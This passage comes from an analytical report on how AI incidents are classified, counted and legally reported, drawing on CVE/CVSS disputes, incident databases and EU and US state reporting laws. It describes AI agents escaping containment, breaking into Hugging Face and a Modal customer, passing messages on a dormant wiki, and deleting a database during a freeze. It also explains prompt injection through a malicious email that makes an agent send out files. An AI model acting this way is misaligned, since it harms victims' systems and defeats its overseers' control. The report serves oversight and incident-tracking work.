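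Four years later, on 22 August 2023, an anonymous person published a CVE record for the bug, according to curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023). The curl team found out three days later from a message to its mailing list. By then the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds scores and other details to CVE records, had given the bug 9.8 out of 10. Other websites copied the score, as Stenberg complained in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023).

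Stenberg asked MITRE to reject the record. MITRE added the disputed tag but kept the record because it saw a "valid weakness (integer overflow) that can lead to a valid security impact", namely unexpectedly frequent retries that could overload a service.

The NVD was more willing to make changes. Its staff explained that they assume the worst case when information is missing, and this record contained only one short sentence. They now proposed a score of 3.3. Stenberg noted in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023) that they had based the change on Reddit discussions in which, as far as he knew, no core curl developer took part.

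The CVSS formula shows how the score could fall so far. For a flaw whose effects stay within one component, version 3.1 adds two parts, caps the total at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0.56 if high, 0.22 if low and 0 if there is none. The other four values describe how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to help.

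| | First score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network, 0.85 | Local, 0.55 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low, 0.77 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None, 0.85 | Low, 0.62 |
| User interaction (UI) | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| Losses (C, I, A) | High, high, high | None, none, low |
| Impact | 5.87 | 1.41 |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 1.83 |
| Score | 9.8 | 3.3 |

About two thirds of the drop came from the impact part of the score. The NVD had assumed that an attacker could read and alter everything and stop the service, but later accepted that the bug could at most reduce availability slightly.

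Stenberg had the better argument about the record itself. Anyone who can set curl's retry delay can already make curl send as many requests as they like, so the bug gives an attacker no new ability. Rejecting the record would also have done users little harm, because they could still have looked up the number and found the reason for the rejection.

### When a supplier rules on its own product

Several people told Stenberg (2023) that curl's only effective defence against such filings was to become a CNA itself, and it did. This lets the people who know the code best make the decision, but they also have a reason to deny that it has flaws. Alec Summers of MITRE told CyberScoop that the dispute and appeal procedures limit how often suppliers can hide vulnerabilities.

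It also helps that, under the rules, other CNAs should accept a supplier's finding that a vulnerability exists but need not accept its denial. In one case in the CVE Board's minutes, a supplier's CNA disagreed with a CNA acting for a researcher, and the researcher's side eventually published the record.

The supplier won curl's first dispute as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), which was over whether a flaw should get a CVE number. Somebody had reported that, under unusual conditions, curl could accept a security certificate that didn't match the site's name. The project fixed this in December 2025 but refused to assign a number, because the conditions were so unlikely that it rated the severity as "lower than LOW". Stenberg argues in *a CVE dispute* that every number creates work for security teams around the world, because curl has about 30 billion installations, and that the project should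 take this work into account even though others do it.

This was a closer case than the one in 2023, because the bug was in a security check and the rules set no minimum likelihood. The rules also favour assigning a number when a CNA can't reach a clear decision. MITRE nonetheless agreed with curl on 24 June 2026, more than four months after the dispute reached the project. In that time it asked curl for its reasons three times and got much the same answer each time. An AI incident record needs a faster appeal if people are to use the record while an agent may still be running.

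### How consistently people score the same flaw

The NVD revised its assessment of curl after getting more information, but people also disagree when they have the same information. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, divided 196 people who use CVSS at work into two groups and gave each group four flaws to score.

Participants often disagreed on basic questions. In one flaw, an attacker stores malicious code on a website, and the code runs when somebody visits the page. When asked whether this attack needs a user's participation, 58 percent said yes, which is the official answer. The researchers also asked about five flaws whether the effects spread beyond the vulnerable component, and participants split about 60 to 40 on each. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did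 better, but about 30 percent of participants had never read them.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their flaws again. The severity level changed in 51 of the 118 repeated ratings, or 43 percent, and 68 percent of these participants changed the level of at least one of their two flaws. The researchers chose types of flaw and parts of CVSS that experts already found difficult, so ordinary flaws may produce less disagreement.

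Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in the published records of 44,180 flaws that both the NVD and a CNA had scored. For 73 percent of the CNAs, the typical (median) record differed from the NVD's on at least one of the eight CVSS entries. Some CNAs also scored flaws differently when their descriptions were identical. Zhang and colleagues asked the NVD and several CNAs for their reasons, and found that some differences were mistakes but others were justified. They also found that consistency had improved since 2025.

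A smaller test on AI agents went much better. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, eight people rated threats on 11 CVSS entries and ten entries about agents. The researchers calculated a severity level from each set of answers, and 111 of 120 (92.5 percent) matched the level calculated from an earlier rater's answers. The raters had practised on two examples, and they never chose a level themselves, so they couldn't adjust their answers to reach the one they expected. But the 92.5 percent isn't corrected for chance, and raters will often match by chance if most threats fall in the same level. The result is a good reason to give AI incident raters practice cases and narrow questions, but weak evidence that they will agree about real incidents with missing logs.

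For years, the NVD was the closest thing to a common second opinion on severity. In February 2024 its operator, NIST, sharply cut the number of new records it analysed, and a backlog built up. People who relied on the NVD then had to use the supplier's type and score, or go without if the supplier gave none.

Readers can also mistake a missing second score for agreement. In data up to January 2025, CNAs had scored 72,122 flaws, but the NVD had its own score for only 44,180 of them. NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that people may assume the NVD agrees with a CNA's score when it has analysed the record without adding its own. When the researchers counted every missing score as agreement, the share of CNAs that typically differed from the NVD fell from 73 to 48 percent. An AI incident record should therefore show whether anyone outside the developer has checked a grade.

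### A second label for flaws that attackers have used

Severity scores do not show whether anyone has exploited a flaw. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS severity scores with EPSS, a system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. When the scores were sorted into levels, the two systems agreed no more often than chance would predict. They measure different things, so this doesn't mean that either is wrong, but nobody should substitute one for the other.

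CISA keeps a separate list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw must meet three conditions:

- It has a CVE number.
- There is reliable evidence that somebody has run malicious code to exploit it on a real system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts count, and so do attacks on decoy systems that defenders set up to attract intruders.
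- There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the supplier.

Scanning for a flaw, researching it or publishing code that could exploit it is not enough to put it in the catalogue, and how easy the flaw is to exploit makes no difference. By this standard, the Toronto worm's attacks on a sealed network would not have added any flaw to the catalogue, but an agent's failed attack on one decoy server could have.

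The label affects how federal agencies must prioritise security updates under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June 2026. According to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*, the four criteria are whether the vulnerability is in the catalogue, whether the system is exposed, whether attackers can automate the exploit and how much control they would gain.

Attackers may be exploiting a flaw that isn't in the catalogue because it has no number or no remedy yet. CISA also expects the attacker to intend the exploit to succeed. That works for an agent if "intend" means only trying to get the exploit to work. If the word implies malice, investigators would first have to establish the agent's motive.

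### Whether prompt injection is a vulnerability

Prompt injection is an attack in which an AI model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. An agent asked to summarise an email might, for example, obey a sentence in it and send the user's files to a stranger. Vendors and security researchers disagree about when prompt injection should get a CVE number.

Vendors who reject such reports argue that models follow instructions in text by design and that no patch will completely stop them from following the wrong ones. A filter can catch many attacks, but somebody will always find wording that gets past it. If every successful wording got its own number, the list would fill up with entries that nobody could close.

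Researchers reply that the user never allowed the email's author to take the files, and that it makes no difference to the user whether faulty code or a manipulated model released them. Although the developer may not be able to fix the model, it can change the product, for example by requiring the user's approval before the agent sends files to a new address. Suppliers have accepted this argument in some cases. In June 2025, Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a user's data with a crafted email.

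The objection about wording can be answered too. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) counts attacks on AI agents from 98 sources, and it treats two attacks as one if they differ only in the wording of the prompt, the model attacked, the attacker's aim or the damage.

Several of the current CVE rules, in force since 25 August 2026, apply to prompt injection, though none mentions it. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must not decide whether to assign a CVE number solely because a product uses AI. It should assign one whether or not a fix exists. But getting around an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.

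These rules support distinguishing cases by their result. A case should get a number if an outsider's email makes an agent hand over files, but not if someone gets a rude poem from a chatbot by wording the request so that its filter misses it. In the email case, the record should name the product that gave the agent access to the files.

The number of identifiers is harder to settle. Suppose 50 products use the same model and the same attack works on all of them. Under step 5, each product gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to build on the model, and otherwise one identifier covers them all. Much of the argument between vendors and researchers is about whether a secure way exists. While a CNA is uncertain, it should assign 50 identifiers.

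Harmful behaviour without an attacker fits CVE less well. When Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes, no outsider had exploited anything. A CNA could assign a CVE number to a flaw in the access controls that let the agent do it, but the agent's decision to delete the database is not the kind of flaw CVE covers. A list of vulnerabilities will therefore omit many events in which an AI system acted against its instructions.

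### What AI incident records can copy

The most useful practice to copy is giving each case a plain number and recording its type and severity in separate entries. Investigators could then number an event on the first day, before they know whether anything replicated or who chose the target, and fill in those answers later. Another entry, modelled on the KEV catalogue, could record whether the event happened on a real system without its owner's permission, which would keep demonstrations from inflating the count.

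Incident records should also have written rules for doubtful cases and a visible disputed tag. In a CVE Board discussion, some participants wanted a panel to settle permanently disputed records, while others preferred to show users both views. Showing both is better for AI incidents, at least early on, because the developer often holds most of the logs and a panel could do little more than decide whom to believe. For the same reason, the 72-hour limit on first refusal is worth copying. A developer should get the first chance to describe an incident involving its own model, but it shouldn't be able to keep the incident off the record by not replying.

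The rule of counting by independent fixes does not carry over to AI incidents. A supplier can fix a flaw once for all its customers, but each organisation that an agent breaks into has its own losses and its own evidence. If cases were counted by flaw, the campaign against five organisations would be two cases, and an attack that used only stolen passwords would not be counted. AI incident databases such as the Agent Incident Registry therefore need their own merge rules. They can still list the CVE numbers of any flaws an agent used, so that readers can find every incident involving the same flaw.

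## Recording the event in an AI incident database

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face has one entry in the AI Incident Database and at least 12 in the OECD's monitor. Two of those 12 carry a label meant for events that have not yet caused harm. Anyone who uses a count from such a database needs to know which events it includes, where its reports come from and who applies the labels.

### Five databases

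Human editors run the AI Incident Database. They attach news articles, court filings and company statements to a record of each incident, so a dozen articles about one event count as one incident with a dozen reports. *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk the project gave at a NIST workshop, explains that the project chose the word "incident" because "accident", "failure" and "malfunction" exclude intentional harm, while "vulnerability" and "hazard" don't describe events. The collection has grown quickly since *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared, when it held just over 3,000 reports on some 750 incidents.

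Two years after the database opened, its review queue had filled with submissions that described a danger but no harmful event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second tier for them, called issues. Editors now distinguish incidents from issues using a test in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). An incident needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence.

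"Near harm" is narrower here than "near miss" usually is, because something independent of the AI system must have prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is near harm, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually isn't. If a firewall stops an agent from sending its weights to an outside server, an editor could reasonably treat the firewall as a built-in safeguard and decline to record an incident, since Atherton and McGregor count surrounding software and workflows as part of an AI system. The same attempt would qualify if it failed only because the outside server was down. The rule avoids counting every blocked action as an incident, but it also excludes attempts that people worried about loss of control would most like to count.

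The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. A model also writes each entry's title and summary. Nobody can submit a report directly yet, but the OECD is developing a way to do so.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. The public can submit reports through its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, where AIAAIC says it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies made worse by secrecy about a system.

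The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies its own labels to incidents from the AI Incident Database, so its coverage depends on that database's decisions about what to include. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents specifically and deliberately includes demonstrations.

| Database | What it counts | Near misses | Source of reports | Who assigns labels | Autonomy field | Replication field |
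|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | In, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Public documents, many of them news | Human editors | Only in an optional taxonomy | None |
| OECD monitor | Incidents (actual harm) and hazards (plausible future harm) | In, as hazards | News articles | Language models | On some entries, filled in by a model | None |
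| AIAAIC | Sudden public events that cause or could cause harm, plus controversies | In | Public sources and submissions | Human curators | No explicit field | None |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database | Same as the AI Incident Database | The AI Incident Database | The MIT project | Only whether a person or an AI was the cause | None |
| Agent Incident Registry | Public disclosures about AI agents, including demonstrations | In, marked as unrealised | 17 kinds of public source | One curator, checked by a second person | Required, with four levels | None |

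Readers can learn whether an agent copied itself only from the free text of an entry, so they can't search any of the five databases for replication or count how often it has happened.

### Where the Toronto worm goes

The OECD monitor labelled the Toronto worm a hazard. The OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Adaptive AI-Powered Computer Worm Threat* explains that "harm is not yet realized but the threat is credible and significant". The label fits the OECD's definitions, since the worm ran on a sealed network.

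The AI Incident Database would classify the worm as an issue, because Atherton and McGregor tell editors to presume that a security demonstration is not an incident if it harms nobody outside the demonstration. The MIT tracker would then leave the worm out, because it labels only incidents. AIAAIC's definition, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, requires a sudden event that takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. A planned experiment fits this definition poorly, though AIAAIC's curators might admit the worm as a controversy. The Agent Incident Registry would record the worm as a research demonstration in which the agent acted and no real party suffered harm. This is the most useful of the five treatments because it separates what the worm did from how the public learned of it.

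The label "hazard" is less informative than it sounds, because the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses it for much more than near misses and demonstrations. In late October 2026 the monitor listed as hazards Poland's purchase of military drones, Google's launch of Gemini 4 Carbon and a warning from Elon Musk about future cryptocurrency thefts. In July it also listed an open letter from economists about job losses. The definition allows these entries because they could all "plausibly lead" to harm, but a rise in the number of hazards may mean only that more people are writing about AI risk. The monitor grew from about 16,358 entries in mid-July to about 18,712 at the start of November.

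### One intrusion, twelve entries

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* covers the Hugging Face intrusion in one record with 12 attached reports. According to its title, OpenAI's models "reportedly" compromised Hugging Face. Dated notes add later developments, such as an outside group's September technical reconstruction of the attack. Daniel Atherton, the record's named editor, inferred the incident date, 11 July, from Hugging Face's first account. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) puts the agents' arrival on Hugging Face's servers two days earlier.

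The record lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties but omits the Modal customer whose account the agents also broke into, even though one of the attached reports is about that break-in. It also has no entry for who chose the target. The system is tagged as an AI agent, a tag that Atherton and McGregor reserve for systems that demonstrably carried out consequential actions in several steps.

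The OECD's monitor produced its first entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), on 20 July, before anyone had publicly linked the agent to OpenAI. It classed the event as an incident because of harm to property. A day later, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) also classed the event as an incident, but because the agents had disrupted critical infrastructure. The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) then dated the attack to 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

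The OECD continued to add incidents into September. It recorded OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work as a further incident in *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). An editor at the AI Incident Database would have treated the pause as a response and added it to the existing record. In *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), the OECD combined the intrusion with a separate case in which OpenAI's agents flooded a German programming site with more than 18,000 messages.

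The duplicates are mainly due to a time limit. The OECD adds articles to an event for four days after the event first appears, and warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A second check compares new summaries with old ones and should catch some of these duplicates, but it evidently missed many here. News about the intrusion came out over seven weeks, as Hugging Face, OpenAI and Modal each disclosed more. Intrusions by AI agents tend to need long investigations, so the monitor will probably overcount them more than most events.

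The two hazard labels have a different cause. A model classifies each article separately, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received. If two out of three articles are classified as hazards, the event is labelled a hazard even if the third reports actual harm. The articles behind the OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) seem to have been mainly about a new product feature and to have mentioned the break-in only as background. The entry's explanation says no harm has occurred, directly below a summary that reports operational disruption. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) has the same contradiction. The summary and the label are produced in separate steps, and apparently nothing in the process compares them.

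The monitor can also make the opposite mistake and put separate events in one entry. In December 2026, one OECD entry covered both a test on a simulated network in Britain and real attacks on government services in Canada. To count real intrusions by AI accurately, somebody would have to split that entry and merge the 12 others.

The monitor's newer autonomy field doesn't help much either. None of the 12 Hugging Face entries has this field, and where a model has filled it in, the results can be odd. For example, the OECD labels smart glasses that students used to cheat in an exam as "high-action autonomy (human-out-of-the-loop)". The glasses may answer questions without help, but the students decide to cheat, choose the exam and write down the answers.

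### How often labellers agree

The 12 entries provide an accidental test of consistency. Ten are labelled "incident" and two "hazard", so two entries picked at random would have the same label about 70 percent of the time (46 of the 66 possible pairs). This figure slightly misrepresents the models' consistency, since each entry drew on different articles, but it fairly measures the consistency a user of the monitor sees.

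Human labellers are harder to assess. A second person checked every record in the Agent Incident Registry, but Kumar and colleagues report no agreement rate because the checker could see the first person's labels. Reviewers tend to accept an answer they can see unless it is clearly wrong, so this check finds slips and omissions but doesn't show whether two people working separately would agree. The experiments on software severity scores give some reason to expect they often wouldn't.

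Older labels in the AI Incident Database suggest that public reports often lack the necessary facts. One early field recorded whether an event had caused harm or been a near miss. A page of the database lists 41 incidents as having caused harm, 15 as near misses, and 44 as "unclear/unknown".

### What is in the Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, court records and academic demonstrations, for events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026, and found 602 candidates. The curator reviewed possible duplicates, which had shared identifiers, shared sources or similar titles, and merged 115 of them, leaving 487 records. Each record must have a source that somebody has opened and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. Another 52 leads did not meet this requirement and are excluded from all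 the statistics.

The counting rule differs from the one for software flaws. A campaign gets one record, however many organisations it hits. If a researcher publishes a flaw and attackers later exploit it, the attack gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question about harm. If an agent broke into five organisations in one campaign, that would count as one case here. The AI Incident Database could have one record for the campaign plus a separate incident for any victim whose story is independently useful.

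Each record has a disclosure class, which indicates how the event became public, and a separate entry for whether it harmed a real party.

| Disclosure class | Meaning | Records | Realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | Somebody observed a real attack or attempt | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure | Something went wrong without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | Somebody reported a flaw in a real product | 199 | 2 | 1% |
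| Research demonstration | Researchers staged it | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| Total | | 487 | 184 | 38% |

Keeping the two entries separate helps when an event's label is misleading. The paper on the 2025 email attack against Microsoft's Copilot calls it a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues record it as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. By contrast, one research demonstration counts as realised harm because it ran code on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

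The registry also records the AI's causal role:

- In 380 records the agent acted, for example by deleting files. A third of these involved realised harm.
- In 69 the AI was the target, as when somebody steals data from an AI system.
- In 36 a person acted on what the AI had produced. Harm followed in 31 of them.
- In two the source had only got a response out of a model.

By these rules, the Hugging Face intrusion would be a safety failure in which the agent acted and caused realised harm. It belongs in that class because no attacker had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, though "safety failure" may seem a mild name for an attack on another company.

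The registry's autonomy field has four levels, from assistant to fully autonomous, and describes what the agent did in the event, regardless of what its maker advertises. Replit's coding agent counts as semi-autonomous because it ran destructive commands without approval, but within a task that a person had given it. The scale mostly measures who approved the agent's steps and doesn't record who chose the target, so JadePuffer's agent and the one in Unit 42's case could get the same level.

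### Why 24 percent is not a risk

Of the registry's 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24 percent) involved realised harm. Kumar and colleagues say this percentage is neither the probability that an agent does damage nor the probability that an incident involving an agent turns out to be harmful.

The first reading fails because nobody knows how many times agents ran without incident. Risk is the number of harmful events divided by the number of opportunities for them, and the registry contains no count of opportunities. A company could run an agent a million times without trouble, and none of those runs would appear in the registry.

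The second reading fails because the share depends on how much security researchers publish. The 336 records divide into two very different groups:

- 94 real attacks and safety failures, of which 78 (83 percent) involved harm
- 242 responsible disclosures and research demonstrations, of which 3 (1 percent) did

If researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations with the same results, the share of records with realised harm would fall to (81 + 3) / (336 + 242), or about 15 percent. If they had published none, it would be 83 percent. In both cases, the agents would have done the same damage in the real attacks and failures. A single independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm, and excluding those records raises the share to 31 percent.

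The same problem affects the apparent link between autonomy and harm. Harm appears in 8 percent of records about assistants and 54 percent of those about fully autonomous agents, but 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the figures for the whole registry so that every autonomy level had the same mix of disclosure classes. The share of records with harm then ranged only from 34 to 45 percent, with assistants at 42 percent and fully autonomous systems at 45. More autonomy may well lead to more harm, but these records can't be used to establish that.

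Disputed labels matter less. The curator flagged 113 records in which it is debatable whether the agent acted, someone else did, or the AI was only a target. Adding 44 records of physical machines, such as robots, to the 336 gives 380 in which the agent acted. Harm occurred in 124 of these, or 33 percent. Removing the 65 contested records, 24 of which involved harm, lowers the share to 32 percent.

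1. Leave out all 65, and the share is 100 / 315, or 32 percent.
2. Remove only the 24 contested records with harm, and it falls to 100 / 356, or 28 percent.
3. Remove only the 41 contested records without harm, and it rises to 124 / 339, or 37 percent.
4. The other 48 contested records are currently outside the group. If they can move in as well, the range widens to between 27 and 42 percent, as Kumar and colleagues report.

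The upper limit moves more in the last step because most of those 48 records involve harm. The published limits imply that 29 to 34 of them do. Even so, disagreement about who acted shifts the share by at most 15 percentage points, while the choice of which disclosures to include could shift the smaller group's share by nearly 70.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents, consists entirely of prompt injection attacks. The registry's 92 safety failures involved no attacker, so an agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a database by itself. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in such gaps, but readers can check this one against the test cases.

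### Several taxonomies, several definitions

Once an event is in a database, editors can sort it by the harm it did or by its cause. The best-known scheme for classifying harm comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, which sets out the scheme, separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. It also separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm.

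The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers the causes of incidents. For each incident, it records the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that led to the failure, and marks each answer as known or potential. Of MIT's two schemes, one sorts incidents into seven domains and 24 subdomains of harm, and the other records whether a person or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional and whether it happened before or after deployment.

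Such categories are hard to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released, so the answer to "before or after deployment" depends on the model. The intent entry would also be contested, because the agents meant to get into Hugging Face without OpenAI intending it.

These schemes can coexist because they classify different things. An editor can give the intrusion a harm label from CSET and a cause label from GMF. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes for this reason, although Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. They also point out that schemes based on technology become outdated. One designed before the type of model behind today's chatbots existed would put most current incidents under "other".

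Competing definitions of an incident cause more trouble than competing taxonomies because they determine whether an event is recorded at all. If one database counts the Toronto worm as an incident and another doesn't, their totals will differ, and readers won't be able to tell why from the labels in either one. Sidhu and colleagues add that definitions also determine people's obligations, so a company working under two of them may have to report an event under one but not the other. A disagreement between taxonomies doesn't affect these obligations.

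### What public reports leave out

All five databases depend on somebody making an event public. Atherton and McGregor expect prominent companies, wealthy countries, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented in the AI Incident Database, and events inside private organisations to be underrepresented. Those internal events matter most for loss of control, because developers usually run their newest agents on their own systems first.

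Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 26 May 2026 an OpenAI research model found and exploited a flaw in the package service connected to its test environment. The public learned of this 71 days later, on 5 August, when two OpenAI researchers described it at a security conference. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in by OpenAI's agents within a week, on 16 July, but the May event had no outside victim to disclose it. Without the July break-in, OpenAI might never have mentioned the May event, in which case no database could have recorded it.

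Publicity alone doesn't guarantee an entry, because Atherton and McGregor also presume against including model errors that stay inside testing and have no consequential use. This presumption suits an archive of harm but works badly for recording precursors, since an agent that breaks the rules of a test may do the same on someone else's servers two months later.

Anyone collecting loss-of-control incidents therefore has to look beyond the news. METR took most of its 44 cases from its own tests and Anthropic's system cards. Many of those would have made poor news stories, and most of the cases from tests would probably not have met the AI Incident Database's requirement for harm.

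Public reports also omit details about the events they do cover. In the Agent Incident Registry, 390 of the 487 records have no information on whether any safeguard worked, and the agent's access to its tools is unknown in all 487. Someone classifying an incident will rarely learn from a database who approved a step or whether a copy ran by itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep such information, including the agent's tool use and written reasoning, and give it to investigators on request.

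Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI incident documentation practice* (2026) suggests a mandatory database under federal oversight, which would receive validated reports from the organisations involved. This would help fill in the missing details and capture events that have no outside victim. It would still miss whatever a company failed to notice or had judged unimportant. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. Even an alert from a monitor may not lead to a report. A company that reports only what it has classed as an incident might have filed nothing after OpenAI's alert of 27 June.

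## Deciding whether the event must be reported by law

Laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report some incidents to a government. The duty covers only events that meet the legal definition of a "serious incident" in the EU or a "critical safety incident" in the three states, so developers need not report other events, however alarming.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
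|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities | Little effect until December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the largest general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | EU AI Office | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
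| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | From 1 January 2027 |

### Europe's two duties

Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that judge whether people are creditworthy. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count. Sidhu and colleagues give the reporting deadlines as 2 days for an infrastructure disruption, 10 for a death and 15 for anything else. Reports go to national authorities, according to A&O Shearman's *The European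 Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act has little effect yet because of the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that this law set fixed, later dates for the high-risk rules. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but those sections determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty covers hardly any systems until they apply.

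Article 55 already requires makers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. Companies that sign it send a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The first report is due within 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

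The Code has no obvious reporting category for misbehaviour that does no measurable harm. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents spent two months passing messages to one another on a dormant German wiki. In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the incident, but would not say when the report had arrived. Nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to meet. The agents stole nothing, so the case fits neither the 5-day nor the 15-day category well.

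Unreleased models are another gap. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and that the reporting duty in Article 55 is also tied to market access. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and a regulator could argue that this includes any test in which an agent reaches somebody else's servers. But legislators had planned trials in mind, so the argument might well fail.

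### What the states count as a critical safety incident

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It has four categories, in the text that the legal website CounselStack reprints:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised.
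3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deception of the developer by a frontier model, under several further conditions.

The categories for model weights and loss of control apply only if somebody is hurt. An agent could copy its weights to a foreign server and run there for a month without falling under either category. The statute also doesn't define "loss of control".

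The threshold for catastrophic risk is much higher. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Because the definition depends on the size of the loss, the natural reading is that the risk materialises only when a loss of that size occurs.

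Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt, and all five of its conditions must hold:

- The model uses deceptive techniques.
- It uses them against its developer. Deceiving a customer or another company is not enough.
- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".
- The way it happens "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

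The exclusion for evaluations covers only behavior that the test was designed to elicit. If a developer checks whether an agent will lie by building a test it can pass only by lying to its overseer, a lie in that test is not reportable. This is sensible, because otherwise developers would have a reason not to test for deception. But the exclusion doesn't apply if an agent lies to its overseer during a test of its programming skills.

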